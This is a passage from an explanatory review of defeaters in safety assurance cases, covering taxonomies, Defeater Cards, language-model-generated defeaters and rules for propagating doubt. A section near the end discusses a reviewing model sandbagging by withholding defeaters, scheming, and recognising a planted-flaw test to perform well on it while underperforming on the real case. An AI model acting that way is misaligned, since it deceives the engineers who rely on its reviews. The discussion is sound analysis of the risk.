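- Requirements defeaters: the diagnostics may not cover the communications system, because no requirement mentions it.
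- Structural defeaters: an electrical short may damage the transmitter, and there is no backup.
- Adversarial defeaters: somebody may jam the radio link on purpose.
- Uncertainty defeaters: random turbulence may stop the drone from avoiding an obstacle.

Several of these are ordinary hazards. Engineers looking for ways a drone could crash would probably list the damaged transmitter without seeing the safety case, but they would have no reason to notice that the wind tests left out turbulence unless they read the argument. A team therefore needs to search for flaws in the argument as well as hazards in the system.

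The categories overlap, as Gohar and colleagues acknowledge. In their examples, stronger wind than anticipated is contextual, an undetected change in the wind is a problem with evidence, and random turbulence is uncertainty. The overlap does no harm while a team is looking for doubts, since any of the three categories might prompt someone to think about wind. It would matter if the team reported how many defeaters it had found in each category, because the counts would depend on how it had classified them. Gohar and colleagues also divide the logical category into relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. They credit this division to Greenwell and colleagues, who had tried it and dropped it.

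The evaluation is limited. Gohar and colleagues applied the taxonomy to a case they were writing themselves, for a system that decides whether a drone may fly. This was an easy test because their sample already included their own drone arguments. They leave user studies to future work, so the paper doesn't show whether engineers find more defeaters with the taxonomy than without it.

Other researchers group the same material under the term "assurance weakeners". Khakzad Shahandashti (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, uses it for both logical fallacies and assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence in a case. The thesis divides weakeners into four kinds of uncertainty: aleatory (randomness in the world), epistemic (missing knowledge), ontological (things nobody has anticipated)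 and argumentation (flaws in the reasoning). *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses "defeater" only for argumentation uncertainty, whereas Gohar and colleagues treat the other three kinds as subtypes of one category of defeater. Someone comparing two reviews should check which usage each follows, because reviewers who found "no defeaters" in the narrow sense may not have looked for missing knowledge at all.

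### Defeater Cards

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each doubt, because one that makes sense in a meeting may mean little to a reviewer two years later. They noticed that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which leaves nothing to investigate. To decide what the form should record, they reviewed 46 papers on defeaters and on documentation in related fields, such as the auditing of AI systems. From these papers and their own experience, they drew 16 criteria under five themes: where the doubt came from, whether an outsider can audit it, why it matters and where it applies, how good the response is, and how the debate about it went.

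The card arranges these under six questions, with identifying details at the top and room for comments at the bottom. The card below is an invented example for the hospital's generators.

| Section | Entries |
|---|---|
| Metadata | ID: GEN-07. Tag: fuel. Type: evidence validity. Version: 1.0. Date: 3 March 2026. Status: open. |
| What? | Affected claim: "each generator can carry the full critical load for 24 hours". Description: sediment in the tank could clog the fuel filter on a long run at full load, and the monthly tests are too short and light to reveal this. Source: a reviewer's reading of the test log. |
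| Why? | Rationale: a generator with a dirty tank would probably pass the same tests. Underlying assumption: sediment has built up, since nobody has cleaned the tank for six years. Severity: high, because both generators share the tank. Likelihood: unknown until someone samples the fuel. |
| Who? | Human: an electrical engineer and a maintenance technician, neither of them an expert on fuel. Automated: none. |
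| When? | Trigger: a blackout lasting more than an hour or two. Frequency: rare. Phase: operation. |
| Where? | Component: fuel tank and filters. Context: full load, especially soon after a delivery has stirred up the tank. |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation: sample the fuel, clean the tank if necessary, and run an eight-hour test at full load every year. Reliability and validity: a sample from the bottom of the tank would show sediment directly. Limitations: eight hours is not 24. Residual risk: a filter could still clog late in a long blackout, so staff keep spares beside the generators. |
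| Comments | The technician would prefer two long tests a year. |

An author who had written only "unless the generators fail" would struggle to fill in the trigger or the component. The "who" section lets a later reviewer see that no fuel specialist has looked at the problem. It also has a place for any software involved, including a language model that proposed the defeater.

Gohar and colleagues tested the format on two cases, one for a drone and one for a molecular program, in which developers encode logic in strands of DNA. They have also published twelve more cards from seven systems. The drone card challenges the claim that the aircraft reliably detects nearby hazards. Its "why" section usefully exposes the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. Combining badly calibrated sensors can instead amplify the errors they share. But the card's mitigation,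 keeping the camera from pointing near the sun, would not fix the radar clutter that the description also mentions. The layout makes this mismatch fairly easy to spot, but a reader who doesn't look for it could be misled by a card with every section filled in.

This is evidence that the form's designers can use it, but, as with the taxonomy, user studies are still to come. A card also takes time to write, and a large case might need hundreds. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest starting with systems that change often and have separate development and maintenance teams. That seems sensible, since the maintainers need a record of why the developers dismissed a doubt.

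### Defeaters written for show

Once reviewers expect to see defeaters, authors have a reason to supply ones that are easy to refute. Gohar and colleagues warn about "defeater hacking", which means omitting, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters to make a case look more robust than it is. A team could carefully complete forty cards about faded labels and loose panels, refute them all, and never mention the shared fuel tank. The form does little to prevent this, and may even make trivial doubts look more serious by giving each a severity rating and a mitigation plan.

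One warning sign for a reviewer is that the team refuted every defeater without changing the system or the argument. QNX's engineers, by contrast, found real problems to fix. Other warning signs are that every defeater came from the team that wrote the case, or that the mildest doubts are about the most serious claims. None of these signs proves bad faith, because a good system with a careful argument might produce them too.

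Gohar and colleagues suggest setting formal criteria for completeness, automatically drawing defeaters from logs and failure histories, and using third-party assessment. The last two look more promising than the first. An author can satisfy a rule such as "at least one defeater per claim" with weak ones, but has less control over which faults appear in the logs or what an outside assessor asks.

### What a completed list leaves out

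Even a team that honestly works through every entry in a catalog checks only for kinds of flaw that somebody has seen before. Gohar and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that fixed categories may limit people's creativity, and that relying on existing literature may reinforce familiar patterns at the expense of new risks. The Swiss waste case, for example, claimed that the clay would stay stable enough for at least ten million years, but it considered only intrusions that people could carry out with present-day technology or moderate improvements on it. Greenwell and colleagues found it hard to imagine how the case could have avoided this assumption about technology, but noted that an unforeseen invention could undo the analysis. A catalog can prompt a reviewer to question the assumption, but it can't identify what that invention would be.

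The more practical danger is that the team treats the finished list as proof that no doubts remain. This is close to what Greenwell and colleagues call arguing from ignorance, which means supporting a claim by citing a lack of evidence against it. Their example is an argument that no other hazards exist because nobody has evidence of any. They allow such an argument if its author can cite a sufficiently exhaustive search. Working through a catalog is better than not searching, but it is exhaustive only for the flaws the catalog lists.

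Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues include this problem among their ten defeaters for a hazard analysis, saying that the completeness of the analysis is difficult to justify. They suggest involving people with a broad range of expertise at every stage and using simulations to extend the results. Both should reveal more hazards, but neither can show that none remain, and a reviewer could also doubt how faithful the simulations are. The reviewer could then question the experts who drew up the list of doubts, and then whoever chose those experts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues warn against letting such questioning add disproportionate complexity.

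It probably helps to search for doubts without the catalog first, so that its headings don't steer the search, and then use it to look for what was missed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the claim. Its author would start with a hospital in darkness, ask how that happened, and might discover that nobody on the night shift has a key to the room where the spare filters are. Anyone could later file this under "human errors", a subtype in the 2025 taxonomy, but the heading alone might never have led them to ask about the key.

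## Using language models to propose defeaters

Searching an argument for doubts takes experienced engineers a lot of time. An early proposal, *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, points out that eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that engineers will find every relevant defeater, and suggests using generative AI to help. Large language models can process an argument written in ordinary English and list objections within seconds, but it is harder to tell whether the objections are any good.

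### What the model sees and what it returns

Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues describe their prompt in full in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, small fragments of existing cases without the defeaters. One fragment came from the case for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which has to dump the particle beam before it damages the machine. The fragment contained only a claim that one subsystem will signal to another, within 100 microseconds, that the beam has lost its permit to run, and a rule stating that the argument covers the foreseeable ways this could fail.

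In the prompt, the researchers defined rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters and stated what each can attach to. They told the model to go through the elements one at a time, think step by step, and write its defeaters in the input's format. In some runs they added a description of the system, an example about a light with a defective bulb, or both. A good answer for the CERN fragment would include the doubt, raised by the case's own authors, that a power failure could stop the signal.

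Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used a three-part format for proposed defeaters: what is wrong, where in the argument it is, and why it matters. One proposal for the CERN case was that the system relies entirely on its beam loss monitors (what), that this affects a numbered claim (where), and that the protection could fail if the monitors did (why). An engineer then reads each proposal and decides whether to add it to the case.

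Viger (2025), in a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, argues that using a model to propose defeaters is fairly safe even though models make things up. He imagines an engineer who asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model replies that it is, thanks to the infrared sensors, but the car has none. That error creates false confidence. If the model instead invents a defeater, the team becomes too cautious, but nobody is endangered. This seems right for any single proposed defeater, but a team can still become falsely confident if it assumes that the model's list includes every defeater that matters.

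### Recovery, acceptance and change

Researchers can score a model's proposed defeaters in three ways that are easy to confuse. Recovery is the share of known defeaters that the model finds. Acceptance is the share of its proposals that experts consider reasonable. Change is the share of accepted proposals that lead the team to alter the argument or the system.

A model with high recovery can be less useful than one with none. Suppose reviewers have already recorded ten doubts about the hospital's generators. A model proposes forty, including nine of those ten, so its recovery is 90%. Experts accept twenty of the forty, so its acceptance is 50%. If the team already has good answers to nineteen of the twenty, only one proposal changes anything. Another model might miss all ten known doubts but propose one that nobody had noticed, which is that both generators share a fuel tank.

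### Tests with GPT-4 Turbo

The first GPT-4 Turbo study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, measured none of these. Two researchers graded the model's answers to 22 questions about eliminative argumentation from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average was 1.40, which the paper compares to a university grade of A. The questions tested whether the model knew the notation, and even that knowledge had gaps. According to the transcript in the thesis by Khakzad Shahandashti, when the researchers asked for a sample piece of evidence and a defeater for it, the model gave a claim as the evidence, "The sensor accurately measures temperatures up to 150°C", when a test report would be evidence for that claim.

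The follow-up by Shahandashti and colleagues came closer to measuring recovery. They used nine fragments, eight from the CERN case and one from the air traffic control case that Diemert and colleagues describe, with 20 known defeaters in total. They used three automatic measures to score how closely the model's text resembled the reference text, but didn't count how many of the 20 defeaters it found. Two assessors also rated how reasonable the proposals were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable), which is a form of acceptance.

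The best average rating was 2.94, or "moderately reasonable", when the prompt included an example but no description of the system. Adding the description worsened the average to 3.89, perhaps because the researchers hadn't structured it well. With neither, the average was 4.72, close to "unreasonable". But on one similarity measure, the defeaters from this last prompt resembled the known ones most closely, scoring 0.57 against 0.56 for the best-rated set. A sentence can share most of its words with a real defeater and still make no sense as an objection, so text similarity is a poor way to check whether the model found the doubt.

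The test is also weak evidence of whether a model can find flaws in reasoning. Of the 20 known defeaters, 16 are rebutting, and most describe something breaking, such as a magnet that loses its power supply. An ordinary hazard analysis should find those. The cases were also public by 2023, so GPT-4 Turbo may have seen some of them in training. The researchers had reworded and reformatted the fragments, but the model might still have drawn on what it had learned.

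In 2024 Gohar's group proposed CoDefeater, another process that uses language models to find defeaters. In tests on two systems, it found known defeaters and feasible new ones. These results give evidence about recovery and, more loosely, about acceptance. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2025), Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner call the success preliminary.

### What engineers did with the proposals

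Viger and colleagues asked the developers of two industrial cases to judge defeaters that GPT-4 proposed for nine fragments of those cases. One case, with 317 nodes, was for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The other was the CERN case, with 506 nodes. GPT-4 produced 171 defeaters from three styles of prompt, based on background information, generic doubts and challenges specific to the context. The developers of each case confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

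This figure measures how many defeaters the developers accepted, and it is lower than the quality of the writing would suggest. Viger reports that about 52% of the defeaters were concrete in all three parts and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. If both figures refer to the same 171 defeaters, then at least 27% were specific and well formed but did not persuade the developers. These probably take the most effort to reject, because an engineer has to think about them first.

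The developers were also judging objections to their own work. The confirmation bias that Leveson worries about could lead them to reject good objections, but they also know the system best and can spot objections that rest on a misunderstanding. A panel with some outsiders would help separate these effects.

In a separate user study, eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to them. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring whether generated defeaters lead to changes, but an engineer may add a defeater and then refute it without changing the rest of the argument or the system. The figure would be more informative if the researchers had also counted repairs, as Hobbs did when he reported that QNX's engineers had found more than twenty real problems.

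Most encouragingly, people and the model each found defeaters the other missed. According to Viger, about 23% of the defeaters in the user study came only from people and about 30% only from the model. Practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after making a first pass themselves. It also makes sense to use a catalog this way.

### Two experts and an automatic grader

Acceptance depends on who is judging. In the data from Viger and colleagues, two reviewers gave each part of each defeater a 0 if it was absent or unusable, a 1 if it was generic and a 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues calculated how well the two agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

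κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control (75 defeaters) | CERN (97 defeaters) |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

(Rohlinger and colleagues count 172 defeaters in this part of their analysis.)

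The reviewers disagreed less than the negative value suggests. They gave the same "why" rating to 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, or 56%, but both gave mostly 2s, so chance would have produced about 57% agreement. Each gave only a single 0, so nearly all their disagreements were about whether a reason was generic or specific, not whether there was a reason at all. Still, if two experts differ this much on such a basic question, a gap of a few percentage points between two acceptance rates means very little.

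Rohlinger and colleagues tried to replace this judgement with software. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each defeater into a list of numbers. They trained classifiers mostly on defeaters whose "what" and "why" ratings the reviewers agreed on, and tested them on 92 defeaters, nearly all of which had disputed ratings. Their preferred classifier had an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 is a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1).

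That score appears to count a rating as correct if it matches either reviewer. Where one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, the classifier's rating would almost certainly be counted correct. Its scores against each reviewer separately were between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top "why" rating to 40 of the 42 cruise control defeaters in the test, while the reviewers gave it to 27 and 22. A program that gave every defeater the top rating would probably have done about as well. Rohlinger and colleagues also report that agreement improved by about 40%. For those 42 defeaters, it rose from −0.50 between the two reviewers to −0.09 and 0.10 between the classifier and each of them, but those two values are roughly what chance would give. The starting value was so low because Rohlinger and colleagues had selected defeaters that the reviewers disagreed about.

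So the classifier isn't ready to select which doubts an engineer should read. Even a perfect version would only predict whether reviewers would find a defeater clear and specific, and such a defeater can still be wrong. *LLMs as Judges* goes further by having language models review the whole case, which it says no earlier LLM-based approach had automated. If one model writes the doubts and another selects the ones that matter, a team could complete a review without anyone thinking about the system.

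The defeaters studied by Shahandashti, Viger, Rohlinger and their colleagues all came from GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models are much more capable, so their defeaters would probably be accepted more often. An accepted defeater still might not lead to a change in the assurance case, because a better model can also produce a more convincing version of an objection that the team has already dealt with.

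### The cost of cheap doubts

A model can write a defeater in seconds, but a person still has to check it. If each of the 171 proposals took ten minutes, checking them all would take more than 28 hours. At 25% acceptance, that would be 40 minutes of checking for each confirmed doubt. This effort is worthwhile if the doubt exposes a fault in a car's brakes, but much less so if the hazard analysis had already covered it. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) examines whether defeater-finding adds to safety analysis or replaces it, and what resources it takes. The acceptance figures aren't enough to settle this, because a doubt can be reasonable and still duplicate work that engineers have already done.

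Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, describes some less obvious drawbacks from his own experiments. Almost anything can be a defeater, so a model can swamp the reader with proposals and make the key issues harder to see. He found the process "somewhat addictive" and warns that it can displace actual thinking. He believes part of the value of a safety case comes from the struggle to write it. Engineers understand the system better when they have to work out how their argument could fail, and they may lose some of that benefit if they are given a ready-made list. Bloomfield also sees a model as a possible colleague in the search for defeaters, and found that the dialogue supported understanding. Whether a model helps or hinders understanding probably depends on whether the engineers argue with its proposals or just tick them off.

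A team that quickly discards three proposals out of four could easily throw out a good one without anyone knowing. Gohar and colleagues want a recorded reason for each dismissal, but writing one for every weak proposal would take longer than rejecting it, so a team may do better to ask the model for ten doubts than for a hundred.

### Blind spots that models share

A second model can propose defeaters that the first one missed. Bloomfield gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini the same engineering report and compared the defeaters they proposed. Both lists included many of the same core risks, such as faulty tools and incomplete requirements. Gemini added doubts about the assurance case itself, while ChatGPT added other risks, such as poor version control. Neither model named the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though they did identify its general class.

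He then borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them, release them, and see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish are in both, the estimated population is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, two lists of 40 defeaters with 20 in common would suggest a total of 80. Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70 defeaters from full lists of around 40, and about 30 from only the top 20. He calls the exercise speculative and the numbers "not meaningful", but thinks they hint at an approach.

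The formula assumes that the two catches are independent. Language models learn from much of the same text, and Bloomfield gives this as a reason to doubt the assumption. If both models tend to find the same obvious doubts, m is too large and the estimate of the total is too small. For example, if both produce the same 40 defeaters, the formula gives a total of 40, even if both have missed 30 more. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a search is complete.

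### When the reviewer resembles the system

The difficulty is greatest when the system under review is itself a language model. Suppose a developer uses one version of a model to review the argument that the next version is safe. The two versions have probably had similar training, so the old version may fail to raise a danger that the new version does not recognise.

The reviewing model might also sandbag, meaning deliberately perform worse than it can, by leaving out a defeater it has found. Bloomfield lists scheming, the pursuit of hidden goals behind apparent cooperation, among the things that set AI apart from earlier automation. He cites a judgement by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, that OpenAI's o1-preview had the basic capabilities for simple scheming. That is evidence of what a model could do, but it doesn't show that any model has withheld a defeater.

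An engineer can check a proposed defeater on its merits, so even an untrustworthy model can suggest useful ones. But the absence of further proposals is reassuring only if she knows that the model is competent and honest. When the model is closely related to the system under review, this is nearly the same claim that the safety case is meant to establish.

Using a model from a different developer would reduce the resemblance, though not the overlap in training text. The developer could also plant known flaws in a copy of its case and count how many the reviewing model finds. This would reveal some blind spots, but only for the kinds of flaw the developer thought to plant. A model that recognised the test could also perform well on it and still deliberately underperform on the real case.

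## Settling a defeater and tracing its effect on the case

The team has to settle a defeater before anyone can rely on the case, whether the defeater comes from an engineer, a catalog or a language model. Bloomfield and colleagues allow three outcomes. The team can refute the defeater by showing that it is false, sustain it by showing that it is true and then make repairs, or accept it as a residual doubt.

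### Refute, repair or accept

In the hospital generator example, one defeater is "sediment in the fuel tank will clog the filters during a long blackout". To refute it, the engineers need an argument that ends in evidence, such as a sediment-free sample from the bottom of the tank.

If the sample is full of sediment and a long test run clogs the filters, the team has sustained the defeater and has to change something. They could clean the tank, which changes the system, or lower the claim from 24 hours to the longest run they have tested, which changes only the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention adding a monitor that detects the dangerous condition while the system is running and masks it. Sometimes the case is only missing an assumption that everyone had made without writing it down. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as a simpler repair, because the team can add the assumption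 and its evidence without altering the rest of the case.

To accept a defeater, the team must write down why the risk is tolerable, given how likely the problem is and how much harm it would do. For example, a system designed to survive two faults might suffer three. Its engineers could add the assumption that there will never be more than two, or leave the defeater in the case and mark it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer marking it as residual, because this acknowledges the concern more openly.

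A settled defeater should stay on record because later reviewers will probably have the same doubt. Gohar and colleagues also note that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones. Keeping the record is harder when the team has changed the system, because the old objection applies to a design that no longer exists. The team can mark such a defeater as "addressed", which turns it into a comment, and add a note about the problem and the fix. It can also rewrite the argument to show why the defeater fails against the new design. The rewrite takes longer, but it gives newcomers an argument they can check.

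### Three values and the rules for passing them upward

While a case has open defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues don't try to calculate whether the system is safe. They want to know which parts of the case are still in question. They give each claim, including the claim inside each defeater, one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if the case neither establishes nor refutes it. The values start at the bottom of the argument and pass upward by these rules:

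| Part of the case | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumption with a stated justification | True |
| Claim with nothing below it | Unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual doubt | False |
| Claim argued in a separate case | The value it has there, or unsupported if it has none |
| Claim about what the evidence measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the evidence means | If the measured claim and any sideclaims are true: true when the evidence strongly favours the claim, unsupported when it is weak, false when it strongly contradicts the claim. Otherwise unsupported |
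| Claim above an ordinary step | True if all the subclaims (the smaller claims below the step) and any sideclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim with an ordinary defeater attached | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim with an exact defeater attached | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

If a defeater points to an argument step or a piece of evidence, it affects the claim directly above.

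Evidence has two rows because a result can be genuine and still count against the claim it was meant to support. Suppose the electrician's meter shows that her switch never closes the circuit. She has the reading on file, so the claim that the meter gave this reading is true, but the claim that the switch works is false.

People have to judge whether an assumption is reasonable, whether a defeater is relevant and whether a step makes sense. The rules only carry those judgements up to the top claim, without interpreting any of the sentences. A defeater accepted as a residual doubt has the value false, just like a refuted one, so the top claim can have the value true whether the team has refuted every doubt or accepted fifty of them. To find out which, a reader has to check the list of residual doubts.

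### How one doubt reaches the top claim

Suppose a reviewer attaches a vague doubt to a claim near the bottom of a large case. Nobody has investigated the doubt, so it is unsupported. The claim it points to becomes unsupported too, however good the claim's evidence is. Each step above needs all its subclaims to be true, so every parent claim up to the top also becomes unsupported.

This gives a single reviewer a lot of power, but it fits the purpose of the values, which is to show whether the case is finished. A team also can't settle a doubt just by discrediting the reason for it. Suppose the reviewer suspected sediment because she thought nobody had cleaned the tank for six years, and someone then finds a record of a cleaning last spring. Her reason no longer holds, but the tank could still contain sediment, so the defeater is unsupported rather than false and still blocks the claim.

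When a defeater has made a claim unsupported, the team should check the defeater's own value. If the defeater is unsupported, somebody needs to investigate it. If it is true, the argument needs repair, and perhaps the system does too.

The values don't show how serious a doubt is. A vague worry about one test report and proof that the brakes fail in the rain would both leave the top claim unsupported. Herd, Kelly and colleagues propose a numerical alternative based on Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty and passes all three up the argument. This method can distinguish a small doubt from a large one, but it requires someone to supply credible numbers.

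Doubt could also reasonably spread downward. If the engineers misinterpreted the top claim when they made it precise, everything below that step may support the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues decided that no calculation can determine which parts need revision, so their rules only spread doubt upward.

### Why falsity stops at the next step

When a subclaim turns out to be false, its parent claim becomes unsupported, but not necessarily false. Suppose the hospital's argument is that if the tank holds fuel for 24 hours and the generators run, the hospital will have power throughout the next blackout. An engineer then finds the tank half empty. The subclaim about fuel is false, but the hospital may still have power throughout, because the mains could return after two hours. The engineers have lost their reason for believing the parent claim, but they have no proof that it is false. Concluding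 that it is false would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B".

The rule gives an odd result for the electrician's dead switch. She knows the light won't turn on, but the rule treats the claim "the light is OK" as unsupported rather than false. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that falsity could legitimately pass upward when the subclaims are equivalent to the parent claim, as they are here. Their software doesn't interpret the language of claims, so it can't recognise these cases. They advise using an exact defeater, the precise negation of a claim. If the electrician attaches "the light is not OK" to the top claim and puts the possible faults below it, the dead switch makes the defeater true and the top claim false.

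### Joining subclaims with "and" or "or"

The light works if the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, so a positive argument joins the three subclaims with "and". A fault in any one of them is enough to stop it, so a negative argument joins the three faults with "or". The logical rule behind the change is De Morgan's law:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

The law applies only to the list of parts. The author still has to justify the step from a broken part to a broken light, because inferring it from "if all the parts work, the light works" would again deny the antecedent. The step holds here because the light needs every part, but it would fail if the broken part had a spare.

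For a positive argument about any system with two redundant parts, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend covering three cases joined by "and": both work, only A works, and only B works. Suppose either of the hospital's two generators can carry the critical load. Writing "generator A works or generator B works" and then arguing only about A is not enough, because nobody knows in advance which one will be working. The case where both work needs its own argument because the two might interfere with each other. For example, generators that run out of step on the same circuit can damage each other.

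They find "or" steps appropriate in a positive argument only when the argument is a template for several versions of a system, each needing only one branch. An "or" step makes its parent claim true if the sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true, and otherwise leaves the parent unsupported.

### The light that may soon fail

Bloomfield and colleagues combine all of this in a longer version of the light example. The electrician has shown that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and the argument includes a sideclaim that nothing else needs considering. A reviewer attaches a first-level defeater to the sideclaim, objecting that the light works now but may soon fail. The defeater has three possibilities below it, joined by "or": the bulb is OK now but will soon fail, the switch is OK now but will soon fail, or the wiring is OK now but will soon fail.

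The electrician answers only the possibility about the bulb. She attaches a second-level defeater, an exact one, which claims that the bulb has a long life. The argument for it is a template with two branches joined by "or": the bulb is an LED, or its label guarantees 10,000 hours. The values then pass upward:

1. The evidence shows that the bulb is an LED, so that claim is true.
2. One true branch is enough for an "or" step, so "the bulb has a long life" is true.
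3. This is the exact defeater of "the bulb is OK now but will soon wear out", so that claim is false.
4. Nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the claims that they may soon fail are unsupported.
5. None of the three possibilities is true, so the first-level defeater is unsupported.
6. An unsupported defeater is enough to make the sideclaim unsupported.
7. The top claim needs the sideclaim, so it is unsupported too, even though the claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK are all still true.

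The answer about the bulb is correct but does not change the result for the top claim, because a long-lasting bulb will not keep the light working if the switch breaks next week. In practice, once Bloomfield and colleagues saw that the light could fail in the near future, they would simply sustain the defeater with a one-line assumption and revise the case to have one branch for the present and another for the future. The three possible failures would become three positive claims about durability, joined by "and".

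The rules have a gap when the electrician also answers the doubts about the switch and the wiring. All three possibilities are then false, and if there are no others, the first-level defeater should be false too. But an "or" step with no true subclaim leaves its parent unsupported rather than false, so the defeater would still block the top claim. Taken literally, the same rule also stops an eliminative argument from succeeding, because refuting every fault listed under "the light is not OK" would not establish that the light is OK.

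This looks like an oversight, since Bloomfield and colleagues present that argument as a way to provide assurance. An extra rule would fix it by making the parent of an "or" step false when every subclaim is false and the author has established that the list is complete. Without this rule, the electrician could instead attach the exact defeater "the light will not soon fail" and support it with three durability claims joined by "and". Bloomfield and Rushby also let a team mark a defeater as addressed by hand, with an explanation, when a full refutation would be tedious.

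### Checking the values by computer

Bloomfield and colleagues translate their rules into logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. An ordinary step with a defeater becomes:

`parent_claim :- subclaims, sideclaims, -defeater`

This means the parent claim holds if the subclaims and sideclaims hold and the defeater is false. The minus sign requires proof that the defeater is false. Failing to prove it true isn't enough, so an open doubt blocks the claim. The analysis uses a system called s(CASP), which distinguishes between disproving a statement and failing to prove it. A claim that s(CASP) can neither prove nor disprove is unsupported.

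The translation also makes it possible to examine what the claims are about. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes an addition to ASCE, Adelard's assurance case software. Users label each statement in a case with an object, a property and an environment. For a small drone, these might be "ArduCopter software", "fit for purpose" and "intended environment". The computer then tries to prove the top claim by working back from it, and gives the reasons if it can't.

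The paper's opening example is a case meant to convince a father that his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. One claim is that Tim has never had an accident, but testimonials praising his driving might also mention a minor one. Murugesan and colleagues want software to catch contradictions like this, as well as gaps such as a missing claim about the condition of Tim's car. How much the software catches will depend on the labels authors write. If one writes "accident" and another writes "minor incident", it may miss the conflict. The software can use a language model to suggest labels, but Murugesan and colleagues describe that support as limited.

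It is less clear whether the software applies the rules for refutation. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in their May 2024 report that it did not yet support this kind of reasoning, but in another report that month, Bloomfield and Rushby described a plugin that uses the method to evaluate arguments with defeaters. In September 2024, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* that they enforce the rules, and claimed to support refutational reasoning better than two competing tools.

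SRI International's project page for Assurance 2.0 now lists tools for defeaters and residual doubts in Clarissa, an extended version of ASCE available from Adelard. Adelard advertises automated checks of a case's structure in its own description of ASCE but doesn't mention defeaters. Clarissa probably supports refutation by now. A prospective user could check by entering the light example and seeing whether "the bulb is OK now but will soon wear out" turns false.

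### Doubts settled only on paper

A team can follow every rule and still settle nothing if it answers an objection by repeating the original claim. For example, a reviewer writes "the light is not OK", and the author replies "it is not true that the light is not OK". Bloomfield and colleagues warn against this because the two negatives cancel, leaving only the original claim. A useful reply brings in something new, as the LED did, and usually disputes a particular claim in the argument for the objection.

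Under the rules, a reply to an objection is unsupported if nothing sits below it. But if the author labels the reply an assumption, it counts as true, which makes the objection false and restores the top claim. She is supposed to justify the assumption, but only a human reader can judge whether the justification is sound. A reviewer should therefore follow each refutation down to see whether it ends in evidence or in an assumption.

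Accepting doubts is even easier to abuse, since marking a defeater as residual immediately removes its effect on the top claim. To guard against this, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for an estimate of each doubt's risk (its likelihood multiplied by its consequences) and sort the doubts into three grades. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, so the team must remove or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many together could exceed it, so ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not. Negligible doubts, which might include warnings about programming style, stay below the threshold even in large numbers.

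Static analysis shows why the total matters. Static analysis tools often raise alarms that they can't resolve, and people have to decide which ones are false. If they wrongly dismiss many real bugs, each might cause trouble very rarely, but together they could do so unacceptably often. Bloomfield and Rushby also require the team to investigate any suspicion that a step of reasoning is wrong, rather than accept it.

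The estimates are often weak. Bloomfield and Rushby admit the consequences of a wrongly dismissed alarm are very hard to determine, and for now they rely on experts' best efforts to set the threshold and assess the risks. Still, a reviewer can dispute a rough estimate. If the team has written only "low risk", she can't tell whether they thought the problem was unlikely, thought it was harmless, or didn't consider it at all.

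A properly settled defeater can become unsettled when the system changes. Suppose two years later a caretaker replaces the LED with an old-fashioned bulb. The evidence about the LED is still on file, so every value in the case stays the same, and the doubt about the bulb's life stays hidden among the comments. ASCE can alert a team to changes in linked documents, but that only helps if somebody records the new bulb in one of them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) called the management of changing cases and their defeaters "an ongoing topic".

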